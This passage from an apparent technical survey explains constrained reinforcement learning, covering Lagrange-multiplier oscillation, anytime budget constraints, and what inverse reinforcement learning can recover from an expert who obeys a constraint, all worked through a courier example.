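Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, describe a second, approximate exception. If the budget is close to the lowest or highest cost that any policy can have, the solution to an ordinary MDP is nearly right. With a budget of 0.98, for example, "always fast" exceeds the budget by only 0.02. They found that a widely used set of robot-control tests had such extreme limits, which earlier researchers had picked to keep training stable. Success on those tests is therefore weak evidence of success with budgets in the middle of the range.

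Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example with two requirements. A robot moves among a base and two regions it has to watch. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. If it chooses between its two available moves with equal probability, it spends a third of its time in each place, which solves the problem.

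Suppose a bonus for each step in a region replaces the requirements, with $\lambda_1$ in one region and $\lambda_2$ in the other, and a step at the base earns 1. If both bonuses are below 1, the robot returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time in the regions to meet the requirements. If one bonus is above 1 and larger than the other, the robot stays in that region permanently. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same. The correct policy is among them, but as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out, this gives no way to find it.

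### Finding the right mixture

Trial and correction found the multiplier of 5.10 under entropy, but it never settles without entropy. Suppose the courier's penalty starts at 3.90 and the step size is 1. The best policy is "always fast", which overspends by 0.75, so the penalty rises to 4.65. The best policy is now "always slow", which underspends by 0.25, so the penalty falls to 4.40. "Always slow" remains the best policy as the penalty falls to 4.15 and then to 3.90, where the cycle begins again. One policy in every four is "always fast", so the average share of fast trips is correct, but no single policy in the sequence has that share.

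Moskovitz and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a simulated two-legged walker to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. The learning curves looked smooth when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the walker alternated between walking upright, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which earned no reward, so stopping the training left it with one behaviour or the other.

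Szepesvári suggests changing the relative speeds of the two updates. He simulated a problem with one state and two actions, in which the agent had to take the less rewarding action at least half the time. When the policy changed slowly and the multiplier quickly, the policy oscillated but converged to one half. When he reversed the speeds, the policy kept swinging between its extremes. He notes that nearly all papers on learning in CMDPs with two speeds use the second arrangement, and that he knows of no complete proof for the first.

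A simpler remedy is to keep all the policies from training and pick one at random for each run. The courier would then follow "always fast" on a quarter of runs. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that the policy an agent draws may break the constraint badly. A courier who draws once and keeps the result for a year has a one in four chance of going past the school on every trip that year. Averaging the parameters of the stored policies would save memory, but averaging two neural networks' parameters does not generally average their behaviour. Moskovitz and colleagues tried it on a task with only two states, and it did not converge.

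Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keep updating the multiplier after training, using the costs the agent incurs. They include the multiplier in the state, so the agent learns in advance what to do at every combination of state and multiplier. The courier takes the fast route when the multiplier is below 4 and the slow route when it is above 4. If the courier updates the multiplier after every trip, the cycle from 3.90 to 4.65 and back becomes a repeating pattern of one fast trip and three slow ones. Each fast trip adds 0.75 to the multiplier and each slow trip subtracts 0.25, so the multiplier tracks how far total cost is above or below the budget.

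The long-run average cost then provably meets the limit with probability one, and the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The guarantee covers only the long run. For example, a courier who starts with a penalty of zero makes six fast trips in a row before the first slow one. In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

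On the smaller task with a base and two regions, this method was compared with a standard one that adjusts the policy and the multiplier together. The standard method changed its policy about 8,000 rounds after the multiplier's value required it, because it had to relearn the other behaviour each time. Both methods had the right averages, but the delay gave the standard method larger temporary violations.

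Some methods also make the policy itself converge. Entropy regularisation does so by breaking the tie, but with a small bonus the policy remains very sensitive to errors in the multiplier. With an entropy weight of 0.01, the courier's multiplier is about 4.011, and an agent that underestimates it by 0.1 takes the fast route on 99.99% of trips. Moskovitz and colleagues damp the oscillation without a bonus. At each update, their method doubles the current gradient, the direction of steepest improvement, and subtracts the previous one. They prove that in small problems the policy and the multiplier then converge together, and that correcting only one of the two is not enough in general.

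The multiplier converges to $\lambda^*$, so the agent ends up with an almost fixed penalty, which seems to contradict the scalarization fallacy. Moskovitz and colleagues reply that training leads to one particular optimum of the penalised problem, the one that balances the multiplier. An agent that started with $\lambda^*$ and maximised reward could end at any of the others. They tested this by training agents with a fixed multiplier, estimated by averaging the final multipliers of earlier runs. These agents did worse than the paper's method on control tasks chosen because standard agents oscillate on them. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of ties, because an error in the estimated multiplier would also lower the score.

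Lu and colleagues change the penalty itself. They use an augmented Lagrangian, an old method from optimisation that makes the charge grow with the size of the violation. Leaving out a term that does not depend on the policy, the agent maximises

$$J_r(\pi) - \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\max\Big\{0,\; J_c(\pi) - b + \frac{\lambda}{\kappa}\Big\}^2,$$

where $\kappa > 0$ sets how quickly the charge grows. Differentiating with respect to cost shows that the agent pays $\lambda + \kappa\,(J_c(\pi) - b)$ for one more unit, as long as this is positive. With $\kappa = 10$ and $\lambda = 4$, the courier's charge for an additional fast trip is exactly 4 when the share of fast trips is 25%, and 6.5 when the share is 50%. Below 25% the charge is less than the 4 units of reward that a fast trip adds, and above 25% it is more, so 25% is the only optimum.

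The multiplier can start at zero, and Lu and colleagues raise it after each round by $\kappa/2$ times the overspending. For the courier, this gives multipliers of 0, 2, 3 and 3.5 and shares of 65%, 45%, 35% and 30%, halving the error each time. The result is a single randomised policy, so there is no need to store earlier ones. But it does not come from a fixed penalty, because the penalty for a trip depends on how often the courier takes the fast route overall, which a reward that depends only on the state and action cannot express.

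The paper proves that the last policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and of the limit after a number of gradient evaluations proportional to $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving the error can take 64 times as many evaluations. The proof for small problems assumes that the agent has some probability of starting in every state, and the bound gets much worse if any of these probabilities is small. The paper acknowledges that some regularised methods have guarantees of faster convergence in small problems, but argues that its own method carries over better to large ones. On simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as established methods that lack such guarantees.

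Randomness in the environment can replace randomness in the policy, as when the courier uses the fast route only on the coldest quarter of days. This works if no single state ever has positive probability, a condition that Rozada and colleagues consider mild for physical systems, where small disturbances are usually present. But a deterministic optimal policy can still tie with others. At a penalty of 4, the courier is indifferent between routes on both cold and warm days, so the penalty alone does not determine the temperature rule. Rozada and colleagues acknowledge this problem and remove it by adding small quadratic terms to the objective.

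Exact ties have probability zero if the reward varies continuously. Suppose the extra reward from the fast route varies from day to day, uniformly between 2 and 6. Under a penalty of 5, the courier takes the fast route only when the extra reward exceeds 5, which happens on 25% of days. A fixed penalty then matches the budget without an entropy term or a coin flip.

### Penalties for a ban

A budget of zero forbids the fast route. Without entropy, a fixed penalty can enforce that ban, because "always slow" is the only optimal policy whenever the penalty is above 4.

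The same is true of every CMDP with finitely many states and actions and non-negative costs, provided that some policy has zero cost. Such a problem has only finitely many policies that do not randomise. One with positive cost is worse than the best cost-free policy as soon as $J_r(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi) < V(0)$, which means

$$\lambda > \frac{J_r(\pi) - V(0)}{J_c(\pi)}.$$

If $\lambda$ exceeds the largest of these ratios, no policy with positive expected cost can be optimal. This also holds for randomised policies, because the net reward of a randomised policy is an average of the net rewards of deterministic policies. For the courier, the ratio is $(10-6)/1 = 4$. The ratio can be much larger when harm is rare. If the fast route led past the school on only one trip in a thousand, its expected cost would be 0.001, and the penalty would have to exceed 4,000 for the courier to give it up.

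A ban on states fits the same model if each forbidden state has a cost of 1 and the discount factor for the cost is positive. Szepesvári proposes a discount factor of zero, but then only the first step would count, and the agent could enter a forbidden state later.

When choices are continuous, a finite penalty may not be enough to prevent a behaviour completely. Suppose the courier chooses how far to exceed a safe speed, on a scale $x$ from 0 to 1, with reward $6 + 4\sqrt{x}$ and cost $x$. For a penalty $\lambda$ of at least 2, the best choice is $x = 4/\lambda^2$, which is never zero. This is because the extra reward per unit of cost grows without limit as $x$ approaches zero.

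Entropy has the same effect even when there are only two routes. With entropy weight 1, the courier takes the fast route on a fraction $1/(1+e^{\lambda-4})$ of trips.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Fast trips without entropy | Fast trips with $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | any share | 50% |
| 9 | 0% | 0.67% |
| 14 | 0% | 0.005% |
| 24 | 0% | 0.0000002% |

Above a penalty of about 9, each additional 2.3 units divides the share of trips on the fast route by ten, but only an infinite penalty reduces it to zero. At a penalty of 14, a fleet would still take the fast route about 45 times in every million trips. A record of a thousand trips would probably contain no fast trips, so an observer could not use it to tell this penalty from a ban.

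The difference arises because Slater's condition fails, so the only line that touches the curve $V(b)$ at a budget of zero can be vertical. Without entropy, the courier's curve starts there with slope 4, so finite optimal multipliers exist even though the condition fails. With entropy weight 1, the slope is $4 + \ln\frac{1-b}{b}$, which grows without limit as $b$ approaches zero. The dual function becomes $6 + \ln(1+e^{4-\lambda})$, which approaches 6, the best value under the ban, as $\lambda$ grows, so there is no duality gap. No finite $\lambda$ brings it to exactly 6, so there is no optimal multiplier.

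For any positive budget, the multiplier is finite again. It is at most the reward that a strictly feasible policy gives up, divided by that policy's margin. Without entropy, the courier's bound of 4 also holds for smaller budgets, because the reward given up by "always slow" shrinks in proportion to the margin. With entropy weight 1, "always slow" also gives up the whole entropy bonus, so the bound is $4 + H(b)/b$. For a budget of 0.25, the bound is 6.25 and the true multiplier is 5.10. For a budget of 0.01, they are 9.60 and 8.60. Rozada and colleagues use their general version of the bound to limit the search for a multiplier to a finite interval.

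### Limits on every run

Under a ban, an agent that has kept to the rules has always spent nothing, so it has no need to keep track of its spending. With a positive limit on each run, the right action can depend on how much the agent has already spent. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study anytime constraints, under which the accumulated cost must stay within the budget at every step of every run:

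$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le b \;\text{ for every } k = 1,\dots,H\Big) = 1,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a run. Their example is a car with a limited tank. Fuel used is the cost, the tank's capacity is the budget, and refuelling has a negative cost. It is no help to a driver with an empty tank that the route uses little enough fuel on average.

Suppose the courier makes two trips a day and must keep each day's total cost within 1. The first trip has only one road, and on half of all days a detour sends the courier past the school, at a cost of 1. The second trip is the usual choice between a fast route (reward 10, cost 1) and a slow route (reward 6, cost 0). The courier should take the fast route on days without a detour and the slow route on the others, which earns an average of 8 on the second trip. A courier who cannot remember the first trip has to take the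 slow route every day and earns 6. If the fast route's reward were 1,000, the courier who remembers would average 503 and the one who doesn't would still earn 6. McMahan and Zhu prove that policies that ignore accumulated cost can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, even with one state, two actions and two steps.

A fixed penalty also cannot distinguish days with a detour from days without one. The net reward of the fast route on the second trip is $10 - \lambda$ on both, so the courier takes it every day, never takes it, or is indifferent. If the courier is indifferent, the correct policy earns the same net reward as policies that exceed the budget. Making the penalty depend on the time of day or the route would not help, because those are the same on both kinds of day.

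Sometimes the correct policy is not even tied for best under any fixed penalty. McMahan and Zhu show that anytime constraints include the knapsack problem, which is to pick the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. Suppose a courier can accept or refuse three deliveries, with rewards 10, 7 and 7 and costs 6, 5 and 5, and the total cost must not exceed 10. The best choice is to accept the second and third, for a reward of 14. Under a charge of $\lambda$ per unit of cost, the courier accepts the first delivery if $\lambda$ is below 1.67 and each of the others if it is below 1.4. Any charge low enough for the courier to accept the other two also leads it to accept the first, so no value of $\lambda$ produces the best choice. A separate penalty on the first delivery would work, but knowing which delivery to penalise would require solving the knapsack problem.

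Their solution is to include accumulated cost in the state. The agent starts with an accumulated cost of zero. In each combination of state and accumulated cost, it may take only actions that are certain to keep the total within the budget. Each permitted action updates the accumulated cost and determines which combinations can come next. Some permitted actions can still lead to a dead end, where every available action might overspend, and solving the enlarged problem rules out those actions. Rewards are unchanged, and the result is an ordinary MDP with no separate constraint, which any standard method can solve.

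An optimal policy for the enlarged problem does not have to randomise. If a random policy never breaks the limit, every action it might choose is safe, so the agent can take the best of them. The courier, for example, makes four trips a week with a weekly budget of 1. The rule "fast if nothing has been spent this week, slow otherwise" earns 28 a week, or 7 per trip, and never overspends. A courier who takes the fast route with probability 25% on each trip has the same average reward and cost but overspends in about 26% of weeks. Tightening the limit on average cost does not solve this, because a courier with any chance of going fast on each trip will sometimes do so twice in a week. If the probability is the same on every trip, only a ban on the fast route prevents overspending, and it reduces the weekly reward to 24.

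Once the state includes accumulated cost, a penalty can again reproduce the constrained behaviour. If the first fast trip of the week carries no penalty and each further one carries a penalty of 5, the courier takes exactly one. This is relevant to the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that maximising a single cumulative reward can express any goal. Szepesvári concludes that constraints make the hypothesis too limiting, but the theorem he relies on concerns MDPs with the same states and actions as the original problem. With a larger state space, a single reward is enough to enforce an anytime constraint.

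The enlarged state space can be very large. If the possible costs are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, one for each trip, there can be over a million different totals after 20 trips. McMahan and Zhu prove that the problem is NP-hard in general, though their method is efficient when costs have only a few digits. With two anytime constraints, even finding a policy that meets both is NP-hard. For harder cases, McMahan and Zhu round the accumulated costs down. This keeps the number of totals manageable and the reward at least as high as the exact optimum, but lets the agent exceed the budget by a small, controlled amount.

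The best reward can also jump when the budget changes slightly. For the courier with four trips a week, lowering the weekly budget from 1.99 to 1 changes nothing, but lowering it from 1 to 0.99 rules out the one fast trip and cuts the weekly reward from 28 to 24. The best reward is now a step function of the budget, with a slope that is zero between the jumps and undefined at them, so no multiplier can represent the value of a little more budget.

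## What does ordinary inverse reinforcement learning recover from an expert who obeys a known constraint?

An expert with an entropy bonus and a positive budget behaves as if the reward were $r - \lambda^* c$, so standard IRL attributes the effect of the budget to the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse the case where the observer knows the cost, the budget and the transition law but not the reward.

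For the courier, the error is large enough to reverse the apparent preference. With entropy weight 1 and a budget of 0.25, the courier takes the slow route three times as often as the fast one. An observer who ignores the budget infers that the slow route is better by $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, when the fast route is better by 4. The inferred reward therefore predicts that 25% of trips will be fast if the budget is lifted, whereas the courier would take the fast route on 98% of them.

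### What behaviour reveals without a constraint

Even an unconstrained expert's behaviour does not determine the reward completely. Let $V(s)$ be the largest expected total of reward and entropy bonus that the expert can collect from state $s$ onwards. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total after taking action $a$ first, leaving out the bonus for that first choice. With entropy weight $\beta$, the expert chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}$. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, gives

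$$r(s,a) = \beta \ln \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

An observer can calculate the first term from the expert's policy but does not observe $V$. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that any other function of the state can replace $V$, and that each choice gives exactly one reward under which the expert is optimal. To recover the expert's actual reward, the observer would therefore need one more number for each state.

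Two rewards that fit the same expert differ by a term of the form $\psi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\psi(s')$, where $\psi$ is any function of the state. This is potential shaping. Along a run, the discounted sum of these terms is, on average,

$$\psi(s_0) - \gamma\psi(s_1) + \gamma\psi(s_1) - \gamma^2\psi(s_2) + \cdots = \psi(s_0).$$

Everything cancels except the value at the first state, which no policy can influence. Every policy therefore gains the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. The same holds in a CMDP, because a budget only removes some policies from the comparison, and shaping adds the same amount to each of the rest. Shaping the cost doesn't change which policies meet the budget if the budget shifts by the same constant.

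Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of rewards that fit a given policy under entropy regularisation. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces, where the reward can also change freely on events that have probability zero. More demonstrations do not remove the ambiguity, because two rewards that lead to the same policy produce data with the same distribution, and no estimator that uses the data alone can distinguish them (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026).

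If the expert is constrained, the same reasoning applies to the penalised reward, so standard IRL recovers $r - \lambda^* c$ up to potential shaping. The true reward $r$ is among the recovered rewards only if $\lambda^* c$ is a shaping term. This is impossible when $\lambda^*$ is positive and Slater's condition holds. If $\lambda^* c$ were a shaping term, every policy would have the same expected cost, but the expert's policy uses the whole budget because $\lambda^* > 0$, and by Slater's condition another policy stays strictly below it.

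### A cap of three quarters

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's Example 4.4 has two actions with true rewards 0 and 2, and a constraint that the second action be chosen at most 75% of the time. The entropy weight is 1. Without the constraint, the expert would choose the second action with probability $e^2/(1+e^2) \approx 88\%$. The constraint is therefore binding, and the expert chooses the second action 75% of the time.

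Unconstrained IRL finds rewards that would lead an agent with no cap to choose the capped action 75% of the time. Those odds are three to one, so the inferred gap between the two rewards is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The true gap is 2, and the missing 0.90 is the cap's multiplier. If the cap is lifted, the learned reward still predicts 75%, but the expert would choose the action 88% of the time.

More data would make the observer more confident in the wrong number. The standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.23 with 100 observed choices and about 0.02 with 10,000. The estimates converge to 1.10, so a large enough sample would appear to rule out the true value.

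An observer who knows about the cap avoids this mistake but still cannot determine the gap. If the gap is 1.10, the expert would choose 75% even without the cap. If it is larger, the expert would prefer to go above 75% but stops at the cap. Gaps of 2 and 5 therefore produce the same behaviour, and constrained IRL can only establish that the gap is at least 1.10. This range includes 1.10 itself, the answer from unconstrained IRL, so a constrained algorithm could return that answer and still fit the demonstrations.

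The candidates make different predictions when the cap changes:

| Reward gap | Cap at 50% | Cap at 75% | Cap at 80% | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 (true) | 50% | 75% | 80% | 88% |
| 5 | 50% | 75% | 80% | 99% |

All three agree under a tighter cap, because all three experts would use the whole allowance. A looser cap separates them.

The ambiguity disappears if the budget is slack. Suppose the expert chose the second action only 70% of the time, under the same cap of 75%. By complementary slackness the multiplier would be zero, and the gap would be exactly $\ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$. In a small sample it may be hard to tell whether the cap binds. An expert at the cap will often choose the second action 70 times in 100 by chance, and an observer who concluded from this that the cap was slack would underestimate the gap.

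If a hard constraint ruled out the second action, we would learn even less. The expert would never choose that action, whatever its reward, so the gap could be any number, including a negative one.

These calculations assume that the entropy weight is known. If it is not, a share of 75% shows only that the gap is at least $1.10\,\beta$, because an expert with larger rewards and a stronger preference for randomness would behave the same way.

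### Why a binding constraint leaves more rewards to choose from

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's Theorem 4.5 describes all the rewards that explain a constrained expert. Let $f$ be the regulariser, the strictly convex function that the expert subtracts from reward, and let $\mu^E$ be the expert's occupancy measure. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the set of shaping terms. For an expert who gives every action some probability, the rewards that fit are

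$$r = \nabla f(\mu^E) + u + \sum_{k\,\text{binding}} \lambda_k c_k, \qquad u \in \mathcal{U},\quad \lambda_k \ge 0.$$

Each reward consistent with the expert's behaviour is the sum of the regulariser's gradient at that behaviour, any shaping term, and any non-negative multiple of each binding cost. Slack constraints contribute nothing. Under entropy regularisation, the gradient in each state is $\beta \ln \pi(a \mid s)$, the same term as in the unconstrained formula.

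In Example 4.4 the gradient is $(\ln\tfrac14, \ln\tfrac34)$. With only one state, shaping can only add the same constant to both rewards, and adding $\ln 4$ gives $(0, \ln 3)$. The binding cost is $(0,1)$, so the candidate rewards are $(0, \ln 3 + \lambda)$ for every $\lambda \ge 0$. Unconstrained IRL in effect sets $\lambda = 0$, while the true reward $(0,2)$ corresponds to $\lambda \approx 0.90$.

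Geometry explains where the extra term comes from. The expert maximises $\sum \mu r - f(\mu)$, so no small move from $\mu^E$ to another permitted occupancy measure $\mu$ can increase the objective. Because $f$ is convex, this is equivalent to

$$\sum_{s,a}\big(r(s,a) - \nabla f(\mu^E)(s,a)\big)\big(\mu(s,a) - \mu^E(s,a)\big) \le 0 \quad \text{for every permitted } \mu.$$

The normal cone at $\mu^E$ consists of the vectors that satisfy this condition in place of $r - \nabla f(\mu^E)$. These vectors point straight out of the permitted set at $\mu^E$. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the rewards that fit an expert in the same way for problems without regularisation or constraints, where $r$ itself must lie in the normal cone.

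Without a constraint, an expert who gives every action some probability is not at any edge of the permitted set. If a small move is possible, so is its opposite, so the expression must be zero in both directions, and the vector $r - \nabla f(\mu^E)$ is perpendicular to every possible move. The balance equations determine which moves are possible, and the vectors perpendicular to all of them are exactly the shaping terms.

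When the constraint binds, the expert has used the whole budget, so every permitted move leaves cost the same or lowers it. Adding $\lambda c$ to the reward makes the cost-lowering moves less attractive and doesn't affect the others, so the expert remains optimal. The added term also encourages moves that raise cost, but the budget rules them out. A standard theorem on linear inequalities shows that no further rewards fit. The constraint lets more rewards explain the expert's behavior because the expert had fewer alternatives to reject. For example, the expert's choice of 75% shows that it was better than 60%, but not whether it was better than 90%, which was never available.

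Other regularisers can also hide the size of a reward gap, even without a budget. Suppose an unconstrained courier's objective subtracts $\tfrac12\big(p^2 + (1-p)^2\big)$ instead of adding an entropy bonus. If the fast route is better by $\Delta$, with $\Delta$ between 0 and 1, the best share $p$ of fast trips is $(1+\Delta)/2$. Because no probability can exceed one, any gap of 1 or more makes every trip fast, and an observer who sees only fast trips cannot tell a gap of 4 from a gap of 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that identifying the reward up to potential shaping is a consequence of entropy regularisation and does not hold for regularisers in general. An entropy bonus avoids the problem because it is steep, meaning that its gradient becomes infinite as any probability approaches zero, which keeps every probability in the expert's policy above zero.

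### Which errors matter in a new environment

An observer who only wants to predict the expert in the same environment under the same budget can use any reward that fits. For transfer, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's Theorem 4.12 sets a much stricter requirement. Suppose that a learned reward $\hat r$ must lead to the same behaviour as the true reward for every budget and for every transition law close to the original one. However small the range of transition laws, this requires

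$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + k \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a,$$

with a single constant $k$. Such a constant never changes the best policy, so the condition is sufficient as well as necessary. Multiplying the reward by two, which would be harmless without regularisation, changes the balance between reward and the entropy bonus, so it is not allowed.

The table of caps shows why varying the budget rules out extra multiples of a cost. Varying the transition law rules out shaping, because a shaping term depends on the transition law used to calculate it. Suppose that the fast route ends at a northern depot and the slow route at a southern one. There is no budget, the depots have no reward of their own, and the discount factor is 0.9. Let $\psi$ be 5 at the northern depot and zero elsewhere. The shaped reward is then $10 - 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$ for the fast route, 6 for the slow route and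 5 for the northern depot. A fast trip is still worth $5.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 10$ in total and a slow trip 6, so the predicted share of fast trips is 98% under both rewards.

If roadworks swap the destinations, the true values are still 10 and 6, but under the shaped reward a fast trip is worth 5.5 and a slow trip 10.5. An agent that had learned the shaped reward would take the fast route on fewer than 1% of trips. It would have learned to value a depot that only appeared to matter because the fast route ended there.

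A change in the discount factor can cause similar errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that no method that leaves shaping undetermined can guarantee transfer to a different discount factor, except in trivial environments. With the original destinations and a discount factor of 0.5, the shaped reward makes a fast trip worth 8 and a slow trip worth 6, so it predicts 88% fast trips instead of 98%.

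The same sensitivity can help an observer who sees the expert more than once. A courier who takes 98% fast trips at both discount factors cannot have the shaped reward. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant when there are no constraints. For two environments with transition laws $P^0$ and $P^1$ and $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, the observer can check a rank condition,

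$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,E - \gamma P^0,\; E - \gamma P^1\,] = 2|\mathcal{S}| - 1.$$

Each matrix has one column per state, and its columns span the shaping terms of one environment. The matrix $E$ repeats the value of a state for each action available there. Constants are shaping terms in both environments, so the rank is always less than $2|\mathcal{S}|$. If the rank is $2|\mathcal{S}| - 1$, adding a constant is the only change to the reward that would leave both experts' behaviour the same.

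When the constraints bind, the two experts may also determine the reward only up to multiples of a cost. In Example 4.4, observing two experts who are both at their caps would not determine the gap. Observing the expert's policy once without the cap would, because the expert would choose the second action 88% of the time, which implies a gap of 2.

The rank condition also assumes that the observer knows each policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example where the condition holds but small errors can lead the observer to the wrong reward. The expert receives a reward of 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action in one state has a slight effect, and the rank condition holds however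 slight that effect is. Yet the opposite of the true reward makes both experts nearly optimal, because neither can do much to reach the better state. In a third environment, where actions do control the next state, an agent with the reversed reward heads for the wrong state.

They replace the yes-or-no test with the angles between the two sets of shaping terms, which measure how different the environments are. Two experts in sufficiently different environments then allow approximate transfer to any transition law. One expert can be enough for small changes if the observer accepts a small loss of reward. This does not contradict Theorem 4.12, which requires the behaviour to match exactly.

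### Restricting the possible rewards

An observer with only one expert can instead assume that the reward has a particular form. Suppose that every candidate is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and fuel. Let the columns of a matrix $\Phi$ hold these features, so that the reward is $\Phi w$ for some unknown weights $w$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's Proposition 4.14 gives a rank condition under which such a class settles the question. If the columns of $C$ are the binding costs, the requirement is

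$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,\Phi,\; E - \gamma P,\; C\,] = \operatorname{rank}\Phi + \operatorname{rank}\,[\,E - \gamma P,\; C\,].$$

This means that zero is the only reward in the class that is a combination of shaping terms and costs. That is enough because, by Theorem 4.5, any two rewards that fit the expert differ by such a combination. If both rewards belong to the class, so does their difference, which must then be zero.

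No useful class passes the test in Example 4.4, because shaping can add any multiple of $(1,1)$, the constraint can add multiples of $(0,1)$, and combinations of these two vectors produce every pair of rewards. With three actions and a constraint that caps the third, the class of rewards $w \cdot (0,1,2)$ with $w$ unknown does pass. A combination $a\,(1,1,1) + \lambda\,(0,0,1)$ can equal a reward in this class only if $a = 0$, to match the first entry, and therefore $w = 0$, to match the second.

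The calculation also suggests how to find $w$. If the true value is 1 and the third action is capped at 50%, the expert chooses the three actions 13%, 37% and 50% of the time. The expert chooses the second action $e$ times as often as the first, with or without the cap. The observer can therefore infer that $w = 1$ and correctly predict that the third action's share will rise to 67% once the cap is lifted. Unconstrained IRL with the same reward class cannot fit all three shares exactly with any value of $w$, and the best fit, about 0.58, predicts a share of 53% for the third action. If unconstrained IRL could choose any rewards, it would fit the data perfectly with $(0, 1, 1.31)$ and predict that the third action's share stays at 50% after the cap is lifted.

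However, the observer has to get the form of the reward right. If the true rewards were $(0,1,3)$, the expert would behave identically under the cap. The observer would still infer $w = 1$ and predict that the expert would choose the third action 67% of the time without the cap, but the true figure would be 84%. The observer could not detect this mistake from the demonstrations, because a larger multiplier offsets the larger reward.

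When there is no constraint, a common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. In some environments, this removes the freedom to shape the reward. It does not help with a binding constraint whose cost also depends only on the state, such as a cost for entering a dangerous area. Any multiple of that cost also depends only on the state, so the assumption does not rule out wrong rewards that differ from the true one by such a multiple. To pass the rank test, the observer would need to know more, for instance that the reward is the same inside and outside the dangerous area.

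Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested their theory on a simulated grid with 36 states, comparing constrained and unconstrained IRL for two reward classes. With unrestricted rewards, shaping in a grid of this size leaves 36 free numbers, and a binding constraint adds one more. The theory predicts that constrained IRL is guaranteed to find the true reward only in a class that passes the rank test, while unconstrained IRL includes the penalty in the reward it recovers if the class allows it. They report that the experiment validated their theoretical results. Because the simulation assumes that the model of the expert is correct, it doesn't show how well the method would work for people who follow the model only roughly.

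*Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an EPFL thesis, tested two algorithms for learning a reward under known constraints. One of them, based on an imitation method called IQ-Learn, found a reward under which the expert was optimal, but this reward did not carry over to new dynamics. Given Theorem 4.12, we should expect such failures whenever an algorithm is free to pick any reward that fits the expert, though this algorithm may also have had other faults.

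When several rewards remain, the observer has to choose one. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) criticises methods that pick one arbitrarily and proposes an average over all of them. In Example 4.4, the average would depend on the largest gap the observer considers possible. If the gap cannot exceed 3, the average is 2.05, which happens to be close to the truth. If it can be as large as 10, the average is 5.55, and the predicted share without the cap is 99.6% instead of 89%. The demonstrations give no upper limit on the gap, so the observer has to get one from elsewhere.

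## If the reward is known, is learning a cost different from learning a penalty?

Most research on constraint inference instead assumes that the observer knows the reward but not the cost. Given the courier's 25% share of fast trips and an entropy weight of 1, IRL with a known reward would return the penalty of 5.10 on the fast route. Constraint inference would return a cost on that route and a multiplier whose product is also 5.10. The early methods searched for the constraint directly, and researchers asked only some years later whether ordinary IRL would have been enough.

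### Forbidding one thing at a time

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for hard constraints in environments with finitely many states and actions. They assume that the expert chooses among the permitted trajectories (complete runs) with probabilities that rise exponentially with reward:

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)} \;\text{ if } C \text{ permits } \xi, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

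Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, $R(\xi)$ is its total reward, $C$ is the set of forbidden state-action pairs, and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R(\xi)}$ over all permitted trajectories. The formula is exact only if the environment is deterministic.

Since the reward is known, a constraint can affect the likelihood of the demonstrations only by removing trajectories. Removing those the expert did not choose makes $Z(C)$ smaller and the demonstrations more probable. The best constraint therefore rules out the trajectories an unconstrained expert would be most likely to choose, without ruling out any demonstration. For example, an unconstrained courier with entropy weight 1 would take the slow route on 1.8% of trips. If the record contains only slow trips, a ban on the fast route raises the probability of each recorded trip from 1.8% to 100%.

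With no restriction on $C$, the likelihood is highest when everything the expert did not do is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering one state, action or feature at a time, where a feature is a property that several state-action pairs can share. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Compute how the expert would behave under the known reward and the constraints found so far.
2. For each state, action and feature, compute the share of trajectories that would include it at least once.
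3. Discard the candidates that occur in any demonstration, and select the one with the largest share among the rest.
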